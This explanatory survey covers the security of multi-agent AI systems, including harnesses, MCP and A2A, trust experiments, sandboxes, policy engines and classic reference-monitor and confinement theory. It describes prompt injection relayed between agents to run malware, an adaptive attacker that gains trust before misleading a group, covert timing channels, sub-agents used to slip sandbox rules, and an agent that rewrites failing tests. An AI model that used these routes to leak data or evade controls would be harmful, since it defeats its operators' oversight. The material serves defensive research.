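# Containing systems of several AI agents: trust, attestation, sandboxes and policy engines

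## Agents, trust and containment

An AI agent is a language model, a program that continues text, joined to software that lets it act. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools may search the web, edit files, run commands or send messages. Agents increasingly work in groups, and one agent may hand part of its job to another run by a different company. Containment means limiting the harm when an agent makes a mistake or when someone turns it against the people it works for.

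### From a model to a group of agents

The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else. It keeps the model's state, carries out its requests and applies restrictions. Pirch and colleagues, who call the harness the agent runtime, describe a loop that starts with an event, such as a user's message or a timer. The harness combines the request with relevant history, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools in a list of messages, then sends the list to the model. The model returns its next output. If that output is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or the harness reaches its maximum number of steps.

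Two features of this loop matter for security. Every action starts as a request that the harness can refuse, but once the harness launches a program, that program's effects no longer pass through it. The user's words, the text of web pages and the output of commands also all go into the same list.

An agent can also start another agent, a sub-agent, to do part of its task. For the parent, this is much like a tool call, since it sends out a job and gets back a report. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent software, points out that an unchecked loop can run forever or keep spawning sub-agents until it exhausts the budget. Production harnesses therefore cap the number of steps, the depth of nesting, the cost and the time.

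Agents mostly reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The project's architecture page describes three roles. The host is the application that contains the agent. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server, and the servers offer the tools. The host decides which connections to permit, enforces security policy and obtains the user's consent. A server should receive only the context it needs and never the whole conversation.

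The project's July release notes, Model Context Protocol (2026), include a sample request that calls a tool named "search" with the argument "otters". In the new version, each request repeats the method and the tool's name in its headers, so a gateway between client and server can allow or block the call without opening the body. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only those two headers can see that an agent wants to write a file, but not which file. The sample request also includes a client name, "my-app". The client supplies this name itself, so a server that needs to know who is calling has to rely on the protocol's separate authorisation steps.

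Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which one agent communicates with another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer guide on the site of the foundation that now hosts the protocol, describes the exchange. A client reads the other agent's card, a public description of it, and sends a message that may open a task. The task moves through named states such as working, completed, failed or waiting for authorisation, and produces results, called artifacts. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client sees the card, the task's identifier and its states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Two companies could hardly cooperate without this opacity, but it leaves the client's side with little to inspect.

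### An example: agents A, B and C

Suppose a firm makes payroll software and the government changes income-tax rates. An employee asks agent A, the coordinator, to update the product. A starts a sub-agent, C, on the firm's machine to change the code. C can read a confidential file of real salaries because the product's tests use it. To get the new rates, A sends a task over A2A to agent B, a web-research agent that another company hosts. B searches the web and returns a table of rates with a short explanation. A passes the table to C, which edits the code, runs the tests and reports back.

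A principal is the person, organisation or agent on whose authority an action happens. In this example, the employee and the firm are principals, and so is A when it deals with B and C. Delegation means passing a task, along with some authority to do it, from one principal to another. B's deployer is the company that hosts B and holds its signing key.

### Why the harness must treat the model as untrusted

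Now suppose someone has planted a request for salary data, meant for agents, on one of the pages B reads. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats such text as an instruction instead of as data. B may repeat the request in its explanation, A may forward the explanation, and C, the only agent in the chain with the salary file, may act on the request.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys failures of this kind, grouping them by the boundary at which separation first breaks down. In the example, that is where B takes in the output of its search tool. The failure then crosses the boundary between agents twice, from B to A and from A to C, and does damage only when C's output becomes a real command. A defence could be placed at each crossing, but A's firm controls only the later ones.

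Prompt injection is hard to prevent because language models have no separate channels for instructions and data. In a similar attack on databases, SQL injection, attackers slipped commands into form fields, and programmers largely fixed the problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared the two attacks in December 2025. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes its explanation that a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists the usual countermeasures: detecting injection attempts, training models to rank instructions above anything in the data, and marking for the model which text is data. In the NCSC's view, all of them try to impose the distinction on a technology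 that lacks it. It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them.

The NCSC forecasts that prompt injection may never go away entirely. Pirch and colleagues judge a robust model infeasible "in the foreseeable future", based on the amount of literature on the security of language models. Neither claim is proven, and training could still make injection much rarer. Even then, there would be reason to distrust the model. An attacker can plant many pages and try many wordings, so a small failure rate per attempt can still expose the salary file, and nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of injection,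 and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Pirch and colleagues derive a design rule from this by analogy with operating systems. Designers of operating systems assume that some user will fall for a phishing email, so the system enforces its limits from a level that users cannot alter. In the analogy, the model corresponds to the user, the tools to system calls (the requests by which a program asks the operating system for files or network access), and the harness to the kernel, the operating system's privileged core. Training a model to resist injection remains worthwhile, but the harness's guarantees should hold when that training fails.

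Existing software often falls short of the rule. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four mix trusted and untrusted data in one shared context and check file access at the same privilege level at which they process incoming text. The researchers deliberately chose very open agents, which users extend with third-party add-ons, and left out coding assistants with more tightly managed environments, so the findings do not automatically apply to an agent like C.

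### Four questions about A, B and C

People use "trust" for several different things here, and the example lets us pull them apart.

1. Should A believe what B reports? The tax table may be wrong even when everyone is honest, because B found an outdated page.
2. Did the message really come from B, and did B have the authority for what it asks?
3. What code is B running? The hosting company advertises a certain agent, and A's firm sees only replies.
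4. What can C do if something misleads it?

A reassuring answer to one of these questions settles very little about the others. B's message may be authentic even though its table is false. B may run exactly the advertised code and still be misled by a planted page. B could also send an authentic request for a salary file that its arrangement with A doesn't entitle it to see. Ghumare draws a similar distinction for agent cards in the second part of the guide, where a valid signature shows that the card is intact, but the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work.

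### What the main tools do

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files, network connections and system calls that a process can reach. On Linux, kernel features such as Landlock and seccomp can enforce these limits. A sandbox around C might allow access to the code folder and the salary file but block the network. It limits what C can do when misled, regardless of why C attempts an action. Pirch and colleagues add the condition that every relevant effect must pass through the sandbox. If C can call a helper program that runs outside it, the helper can carry out actions that the sandbox blocks for C.

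A policy engine checks each proposed or observed action against explicit rules, then allows or denies it. Like a sandbox, it addresses what C can do, but it can work with actions that mean something to the firm, such as "send a message to an outside agent", while a sandbox deals with files and connections. It can also enforce a decision about whether B has the authority for a request. A rule written only into the agent's instructions is not a policy engine. Pirch and colleagues observe that such a rule relies on the model alone to follow it, so later text can override it. Engineers want both sandboxes and policy engines to meet the standard of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every relevant access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify.

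The example shows why a sandbox around C alone may not be enough. C has to read the salary file for the tests and report to A. If C's report contains salary figures and A includes it in a follow-up question to B, the figures leave the firm even though C never used the network. Preventing this requires rules about where data may go after an agent has legitimately read it. Security researchers call this information-flow control.

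Attestation is signed evidence, which another party can check, about who produced something or what code is running. A signature made with B's key is evidence that the message came from B. Evidence about B's code is harder to get, because the company that would report on the machine also controls it. One approach uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of what was loaded. Neither kind of evidence shows whether the tax table is correct, so A has to judge the content itself, for instance by comparing the table with the one the tax authority publishes.

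The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, so a smaller base leaves less to audit. Each answer to the four questions depends on such a base. For the claim "C cannot reach the network", the base includes the kernel and the code that sets up the sandbox. It should exclude C's model, because a claim that depends on C's good behaviour gives no protection when C misbehaves. For a claim about B's code, the base includes the processor and its manufacturer's keys.

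### Threat models

A threat model states who might cause harm and what they can do. Four of them recur in work on groups of agents.

A malicious outsider reaches the agents only through what they read or receive. Pirch and colleagues assume such an attacker, who knows the software's source code and default settings but has no access to the machine. They treat the language model as wholly untrusted and the host as honest.

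A peer agent B is compromised when an attacker controls it, or when it has taken in injected instructions and passes them on. Jing and colleagues attribute the failure to trusting messages between agents by default. Agents forward messages, summarise them and store them in shared memory, which makes the damage harder to undo than in a single agent.

The dishonest host is the company that runs B. It might substitute a cheaper model, read what A sends or alter B's reply, and A2A's opacity would make any of this hard to notice.

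The last case has no attacker. C may go beyond its task in order to complete it, for example by rewriting a failing test or copying the salary file somewhere convenient. The runaway loops that Zhou and colleagues describe are a mild form of the same problem.

The defences line up against these threats quite unevenly.

| Threat | Signature on B's messages | Attestation of B's code | Sandbox or policy engine around C |
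|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious outsider | Stops an impostor, but B will sign a report based on a planted page | No help if the genuine code was misled | Limits the damage |
| Compromised peer | No help if the attacker can use B's key | Can reveal altered code, but not a poisoned memory | Limits the damage |
| Dishonest host | No help, because the host holds the key | Can reveal substituted code, if the processor withstands its owner | Limits what a false reply can cause, but does not protect data already sent to B |
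| Agent that oversteps | No bearing on C | No bearing on C | Limits C to what the rules permit |

### Kinds of evidence

Experiments on trust place models in staged exchanges and measure how often they accept a false or hostile message. The rates are specific to the models and prompts tested and may change with the next model release. Security theory instead derives which rules a monitor can enforce regardless of what the model does. Its results hold as long as its assumptions match the real system.

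Some protocol designs come with proofs, which can show that nobody can forge a message or widen a permission as long as keys stay secret and the software follows the design. Checking that the software does follow the design requires a working system. Developers who build and measure a sandbox or policy engine can report its overhead and the share of attacks it blocks, usually on tests they chose themselves. Head-to-head tests run several defences against the same tasks and attacks, so the results can be compared. Product documentation and incident reports show what companies ship and what has gone wrong in use, but they seldom record how many runs passed without trouble, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

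## Experiments on how far agents trust one another

In the payroll example, the planted request reaches agent C after B and A have passed it on, so it looks like an ordinary instruction from a fellow agent. C's model may trust it more than the same words from a stranger or a web page. Researchers have tested this by staging exchanges in which one agent plays the attacker or relays the attacker's message without detecting it.

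### The same harmful request by three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make agents install and run malware on a test machine. They tested 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models, and delivered the harmful request in three ways.

| Route | Set-up | Models that ran the malware |
|---|---|---|
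| Direct | A user sends the request to an agent with a command line | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | An innocent user asks a question, and the agent finds the request hidden in a document it looks up | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Peer agent | The agent that reads the document has no command line and passes the request to one that does | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Whenever the attack succeeded by either of the last two routes, the user still received a correct answer to the original question, so nothing in the reply revealed the attack.

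Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but the evidence that models trust peers more than other sources comes from only three of the 18 tested. Llama 4 refused both the direct request and the retrieved one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused only the retrieved one. All three ran the malware when a peer asked. The other 15 models ran it on every route, so the test can't show whether they trust peers more.

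The researchers wrote six versions of the request, ran each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of working, 18 attempts would produce at least one success about 85% of the time. The percentages therefore show how many models a persistent attacker can get through, and the success rate of a single attempt could be much lower. Earlier versions of the paper tested fewer models and reported lower percentages. The rise is not evidence that models became easier to attack, because changing the set of models changes the percentages, and any extra wording or repeat can raise but never lower the number of models counted as vulnerable.

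However, repeated tries don't fully explain the peer result. When Lupinacci and colleagues measured individual versions of the request, the most effective version through a peer had a success rate of 1.000, compared with 0.778 for the most effective version through a retrieved document.

A more serious problem is that the routes differ in more than the sender. In the direct and retrieved cases, the harmful command came with text meant to persuade the model to run it. In the peer case, the first agent passed on the bare command, and the second agent's only job was to carry out what it received. The second model may have complied because a peer asked, because the suspicious persuasive text was gone, or because its job was to run commands. Having a human user send the same bare command to the same agent would help separate these explanations, but none of the three routes does this. Lupinacci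 and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in arguing that keeping the agents' internal structure constant isolates trust as the only relevant factor.

Their follow-up gives some reason for doubt. They repeated the test on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing the command line with a tool meant only for checking network connections. Direct and retrieved requests still got a harmful command through. The peer route failed on all three models because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and dropped the rest. When the researchers substituted a file-search tool that can also start other programs, the peer route worked on all three again. Its success therefore depended on the second agent's tools, since the relationship between the two agents had not changed.

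Lupinacci and colleagues call this pattern "capability implies permission". In the direct test, five models identified the request as malicious and carried it out anyway. To measure the models' own resistance, the researchers gave the agents only minimal security instructions and an ordinary user's privileges. A product with a sandbox or a stricter prompt could do better.

### Changing the level of trust

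In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) varied how far one agent should trust another. One agent, the custodian, holds sensitive information, and a second, the seeker, needs some of it for a task. For example, a seeker preparing a budget needs the total payroll but no names or individual salaries. The main measure is the over-exposure rate, the share of exchanges in which the final output contains more information than the task requires.

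The researchers ran 1,488 exchanges across 19 invented scenarios set in a business, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony. They assigned the custodian a trust coefficient of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. These are the over-exposure rates for four models on AgentScope, a software framework for running groups of agents:

| Model | Low trust (0.1) | Default trust (0.5) | High trust (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
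| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The scenario texts show that the coefficient stands for wording in the custodian's prompt, not a measured quantity. The wording ranges from saying that the custodian doesn't trust the seeker at all to saying that it trusts the seeker very much. The experiment therefore partly measures whether models follow an instruction to be trusting. This is useful to know because developers write such instructions when they describe one agent to another as a reliable colleague. But a value of 0.9 in this study doesn't correspond to any particular level of trust in another system.

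The framework the agents ran on had an effect of similar size. With DeepSeek as the model and a prompt that set trust low, the over-exposure rate was 0.12 on AgentScope, 0.26 on LangGraph and 0.38 on AutoGen, a threefold difference that an experiment varying only the prompt would miss. At high trust the three rates were much closer, between 0.47 and 0.56.

Results for individual scenarios are also less steady than the averages. The 1,488 exchanges cover six pairings of model and framework, so each pairing has roughly four exchanges per scenario and trust level. Many of the individual rates are exactly 0 or 1. In one business scenario with DeepSeek on AutoGen, exposure fell from 0.8 at low trust to 0.4 at high trust. Xu and colleagues consider the sample adequate for overall trends but too small for fine-grained analysis.

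Some over-exposures may also be reasonable. In one scenario, a warehouse full of gold is on fire, and the manager needs an employee's help to move the gold, which requires the password. A sensible manager might well give the password to a trusted employee, but this counts as a leak under the study's strictest scoring, which allows no sensitive information in the output. GPT never over-exposed information in this scenario at low trust and always did at the two higher levels. The average over-exposure rate was 0.41 for emergencies and out-of-scope requests, compared with 0.20 for outright impersonation. Xu and colleagues infer that well-meant cooperation is more dangerous than an obvious attack, but some of the gap may come from scoring reasonable help as failure.

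### How one stubborn agent moves a group

With three or more agents, an opinion can also come back to an agent through others who have absorbed it. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to explain how people revise their opinions in a group. Each agent starts with an initial belief. In every round, it forms a new opinion from that belief, its current opinion and what its neighbours think:

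new opinion = g × initial belief + (1 − g) × [a × current opinion + (1 − a) × neighbours' weighted average]

Here g is the agent's stubbornness, its attachment to where it began, and a is its inertia, its reluctance to move from where it is now. Both lie between 0 and 1. Once opinions stop changing, the two combine into a single number, the agent's susceptibility s:

s = (1 − g)(1 − a) / (1 − (1 − g)a)

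The agent then settles at (1 − s) times its initial belief plus s times its neighbours' average. If g is zero, s equals 1 unless inertia is complete. An agent with nothing anchoring it to its initial belief therefore ends up adopting the belief of a fully stubborn neighbour, even if it changes its mind slowly.

Suppose three agents discuss a question with two possible answers, and let each opinion be the probability an agent gives to the second answer. Two honest agents start at 0. The third is an attacker that never moves from 1. Each honest agent gives equal weight to the other two. By symmetry, both honest agents settle at the same point, x. Each one hears the attacker at 1 and its honest colleague at x, which average (1 + x)/2. Their initial beliefs are 0 and add nothing, so

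x = s(1 + x)/2, which gives x = s/(2 − s).

With s = 0.8, the honest agents settle at 0.67, so they choose the attacker's answer if they pick the likelier one. With s = 0.4, they settle at 0.25 and keep their own. If inertia is zero and s = 0.8, they reach 0.40, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.65 in the first four rounds. The attacker's direct influence accounts for 0.40 of the final 0.67, and the rest comes from the honest agents repeating to each other what they took from the attacker. At s = 0.4, this repetition adds only 0.05.

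For a larger group with n honest agents who weigh everyone else equally, the same reasoning gives x = s/(n − (n − 1)s). At s = 0.8, increasing the number of honest agents from two to seven lowers x from 0.67 to 0.36. Halving the susceptibility to 0.4 in the original group of three lowers x further, to 0.25.

An attacker's influence also depends on the shape of the network. In a star, one central agent talks to all the others, and they talk only to it. If the attacker controls the central agent, every other agent settles at s, however many there are. In the payroll example, A is the centre, so an attacker who controls A is in a much stronger position than one who controls B.

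Abedini and colleagues checked the equation against actual discussions between agents. Groups of four, six or eight agents, including one attacker, spent ten rounds on multiple-choice questions. A hundred questions tested common sense and a hundred asked which software tool suits a given request. The attacker's prompt contained a randomly chosen wrong answer and instructions to keep defending it. After every round, each agent reported how likely it considered each option. The researchers fitted the equation to these reports afterwards, and the agents never used it themselves.

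Across six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the fitted equation explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the reported beliefs. The researchers also fitted it to the first seven rounds and used it to predict the last three, where it explained between 77% and 97%. Opinions usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also do well on this second test.

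The predictions about network shape are more useful for security, and the experiments supported them. Abedini and colleagues used questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker, then measured the share of those agents that switched to a wrong answer when an attacker was present. In groups of six, the average was 65% with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% when all the agents talked to one another, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. The order was the same across the models, though the rates differed widely.

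An attacker may not need its own agent to interfere with a group. Abedini and colleagues cite the agent-in-the-middle study by He and colleagues (2025), which found that intercepting a single communication channel can steer the group's decision or degrade its reasoning. Signing messages can expose changes made in transit.

### From staged exchanges to working agents

All three experiments depend on roles that the researchers wrote into prompts. This is reasonable for the attacker, because a real attacker would also choose the most effective behaviour. It is harder to justify for the honest agents. Xu and colleagues tell the custodian to trust the seeker, and Lupinacci and colleagues make the second agent a pure executor. Real systems do contain such agents, but these studies don't show how common they are.

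The choice of models also limits these results. Most of the models Lupinacci and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2025, and the Llama model with the steepest rise in Xu and colleagues' results is very small by current standards. Abedini and colleagues used newer models and found much more variation. In the setting they later used to test defences, an attacker facing no defence persuaded 49% of honest agents on Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, but only 9% on GPT-OSS 120B. This counts against any claim that all models give in to their peers, but it isn't a replication of the malware result, since changing a quiz answer is quite different from running a harmful command.

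More capable models are not necessarily safer. Lupinacci and colleagues found that larger open models resisted malicious requests better than smaller ones when the requests were made directly or appeared in retrieved text, but had no advantage when another agent made the request. They also describe work by Lee and colleagues on malicious prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent, in which more powerful models carried out the attack more effectively, perhaps because models that are better at following complicated instructions are also better at following an attacker's.

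Finally, all of these exchanges are short. Lupinacci and colleagues started a new conversation for each run. Xu and colleagues cleared the agents' memory and switched off tools and network access, and Abedini and colleagues had agents discuss one question at a time. Agents in real use may deal with each other for weeks and keep notes. Abedini and colleagues cite *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl and colleagues, 2025), which found that agents can infer each other's reliability and form trust through interaction. A longer history could help an agent recognise a bad source, but it could also let a patient attacker build trust by giving good answers first.

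### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to make agents less trusting. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, low trust reduced exposure to between 0.05 and 0.13 on AgentScope. But the Friedkin–Johnsen model shows that low trust may also keep agents from accepting a correct answer. Its equations don't take into account which opinion is true, so they give the same result if the agent that never moves from 1 is right. With s = 0.4, two mistaken agents would then move only a quarter of the way towards the correct answer. Abedini and colleagues similarly warn that stubbornness makes agreement harder and gives too much influence to honest agents that are stubborn but not very competent.

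Adding honest agents avoids this problem. In Abedini and colleagues' tests, going from four agents to eight generally reduced attack success, though it could not overcome an attacker at the centre of a star network. More agents also require more computation. If every agent reads every other agent's message, four agents exchange 12 messages per round and eight exchange 56. The extra agents also need some independence from one another. For example, five more research agents won't help A if they all read the same planted page.

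Xu and colleagues tested two ways to protect information while leaving trust high. One splits the sensitive material among several custodians, so a seeker needs pieces from a minimum number of them to reconstruct it. The other adds a guardian agent that checks replies before they go out, and gives the custodian coaching and prepared refusals.

| Over-exposure at low / default / high trust | DeepSeek | Llama 3 8B |
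|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.12 / 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.22 / 0.71 |
| Split information | 0.21 / 0.30 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.25 / 0.38 |
| Guardian agent | 0.10 / 0.33 / 0.40 | 0.09 / 0.24 / 0.36 |

Both defences reduce exposure considerably at high trust. For Llama, they slightly increase it at low and default trust, and splitting does the same for DeepSeek at low trust. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase under splitting to the extra turns and metadata, which their conservative measure counts as slight exposure. A developer using Llama who can keep trust low does better with no defence (0.05) than with either defence at high trust. Splitting also works poorly for tasks that need all of the data. C's tests run on the complete salary file, so C would have to reassemble the pieces.

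Xu and colleagues say that these defences don't materially reduce task success, and that higher trust raises it. Their evidence for the second claim includes an increase for Llama from 0.05 at low trust to 0.71 at high trust, but these figures are its over-exposure rates. The study therefore doesn't separately show how many tasks agents complete at each level of trust, and the defences' effect on task completion remains unknown.

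Abedini and colleagues propose a more selective remedy, which lowers trust only in agents that perform badly. The system's owner scores each agent on questions with known answers and attaches the score to its messages. The other agents' prompts tell them to rank their peers by score and follow the most trusted ones. In one version, the owner sets the scores from ten trial questions and then freezes them. In another, all agents start with equal scores, which the owner updates using a random fifth of the real questions. A third version combines the two. The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker that answers the trial questions correctly and then defends wrong answers.

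| Share of honest agents turned | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no defence | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary attacker, random updates | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary attacker, frozen scores | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive attacker, frozen scores | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
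| Adaptive attacker, trial questions and random updates | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Frozen scores work well against an attacker that gives wrong answers from the start, but they greatly help one that waits before doing so. On GPT-OSS 120B, they raise the waiting attacker's success rate from 9% with no defence to 95%, because the system tells the other agents to believe it. Random updates undo much of this harm. But on three of the five models, the adaptive attacker still does better against the combined defence than an ordinary attacker does against no defence. Abedini and colleagues describe their adaptive attacker as a worst case, since it knows which questions are the trial ones.

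According to its conference abstract, the method in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* reduces attackers' influence "without sacrificing cooperative performance". The comparison above measures only the reduction in influence. A group could resist an attacker and still answer fewer ordinary questions correctly, for instance if a competent agent does badly on the trial questions by chance and loses its influence. The scores also require questions whose answers the owner already knows. A's firm could test B on last year's tax rates, but good answers wouldn't show that B can find this year's.

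In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), which Xu and colleagues cite, Peigné and colleagues studied how malicious instructions spread through a group of agents. They found that defences could contain the spread but often made the agents worse at working together. To find out whether that happens in a particular system, its developer would have to run the same ordinary tasks with the defence on and off and count the finished tasks as well as the blocked attacks.

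## What security theory says can be enforced

The trust experiments measured how often particular models complied with particular messages. Most of the relevant security theory predates language models, but it applies to agents because a guarantee that covers any hostile program also covers a model that has read a web page planted by an attacker.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and a panel of specialists studied how to make that safe. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the panel's answer. The panel assumed a malicious user who already has an account and can run programs, so a barrier around the machine is no defence. Instead, a reference monitor compares every access by a subject (a user or program) to an object (a file, a device or another program)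 with a list of what that subject may do. Anderson gave three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other requirements itself.
3. It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

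Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system's code ran, including when that code acted for a user. The operating system as a whole couldn't serve as the monitor either, because nobody could fully analyse its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

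In an agent system, the model is the subject, and files, tools and other agents are objects. The harness can check every tool call but not the file accesses of a program that C has started, so the kernel has to be the monitor for files. The four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined don't meet the first requirement, because their file checks aren't isolated from the processing of untrusted text. A second language model that reviews commands can't be completely analysed, as a monitor must be. It may still stop many attacks, but it can't support a guarantee.

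Anderson was also sceptical of testing by hired attackers. They can reveal flaws, but if they fail to break in, the system's security is still unknown. The same is true of a sandbox that survives a round of attacks.

### The confinement problem

Access checks can keep C away from files it doesn't need, but they don't help with the salary file, which C has to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that may secretly pass the data to the service's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence. In the payroll example, the firm is the customer, C is the service, and an attacker who has misled C takes the owner's place.

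Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds, and each has a counterpart in an agent system.

| Channel | Lampson's examples | Counterparts for C |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the owner can read, or a lock on a file | Saved notes, a scratch file |
| Legitimate | The bill for the service | The report to A |
| Covert, never meant to carry information | The program's effect on the system's speed | How long C takes, how many tool calls it makes |

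Even a slow covert channel can do damage. Suppose an outsider can distinguish 16 lengths of time that C might take to finish a task. Each task can then convey four bits, since 2⁴ = 16. A salary below 128,000, rounded down to the nearest thousand, fits in seven bits, so two tasks are enough to reveal it.

The simplest remedy is to forbid the confined program from calling any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical. Under his alternative, a transitivity rule, the system must also confine any program that a confined program calls, unless the customer trusts it. For agents, this means that any sub-agent C starts must run under C's restrictions. If the harness starts sub-agents outside C's sandbox, C can use them to get around its restrictions.

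Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between calls and that the caller determine what goes into its legitimate and covert channels. The firm could allow C to report only "pass" or "fail" after a fixed time, which would limit these two channels to one bit per task. Such limits take substantial resources to enforce, so Lampson suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage only cap a covert channel's capacity. These measures don't help with B, because the firm doesn't control the machine B runs on.

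### The confused deputy

Confinement deals with where data can go after something has misled C. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains how a program can misuse a permission it properly holds. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

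Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to indicate which it was using for a particular write. His remedy was capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and permit its use. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct output there.

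C is a deputy in this sense because it holds the firm's permission to read salaries and reads text that originated with B. *SoK* (2025), a review of authorisation in agent systems, gives a simpler example. An agent with permission to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on the text it reads.

Capabilities help less here than they did at Tymshare. They stop B from giving C access to a new file just by naming it, but C already holds a capability for the salary file. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so its programmers could have attached the right authority to each. C's model has no such separation and may not identify whose request it is carrying out. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) formally defines freedom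 from such attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which restricts how untrusted data may influence trusted results. For agents, this suggests tracking where an instruction came from as well as which files C can open.

### What a monitor can enforce on a single run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches the steps of one run and can only stop the program. He represented a system as the set of all its possible runs. The monitor has no access to the other runs or to the future, which leads to three conditions:

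- The policy must judge each run by itself.
- If the monitor rejects a partial run, it must also reject every continuation, because the program might have stopped at that point.
- Any run that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which rule out some "bad thing". More exactly, if a run breaks a safety property, then after some finite number of steps every possible continuation also breaks it. Schneider's theorem is that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

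One of his examples, translated to the payroll firm, is the rule "no network after reading the salary file". A security automaton for it has two states:

```
               reads the salary file
 --> [NOT READ] ----------------------> [READ]

 NOT READ: every other step stays here
 READ:     every step except network use stays here
           network use has no arrow, so the monitor stops C
```

If C downloads a code library and then runs the tests, the monitor allows both steps and moves to READ when the tests open the salary file. If C then tries another download, the monitor stops the run. The monitor needs only one bit of memory and doesn't need information about why C is using the network.

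The policy depends heavily on how it defines "network use." Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that whoever writes the policy has to identify them all. Starting a sub-agent is one such way. If C reads the file and then starts a sub-agent whose automaton begins in NOT READ, C can put the salaries in the sub-agent's instructions, and the sub-agent can send them out. To prevent this, the sub-agent's automaton has to begin in the same state as C's.

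The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" isn't a safety property, because the confirmation could always still come. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a gate in front of an agent's tools can't enforce this rule. The gate can't retract a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment would interfere with a run in which the confirmation was coming. A monitor that can hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, but many tools don't allow this delay. A deadline measured in steps turns such a promise into a safety property, but the monitor can only stop the agent at the deadline, which prevents a violation without fulfilling the promise.

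Not every safety property is enforceable either. Schneider's counterexample is a policy that limits how many seconds a user can wait for a resource, which no monitor can enforce because it can't stop time. Ray adds a difficulty specific to agents. A gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers exactly, but it can enforce "never email personal data to an unapproved address" only as reliably as personal data can be detected, and any detector will make mistakes.

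### Why information flow involves more than one run

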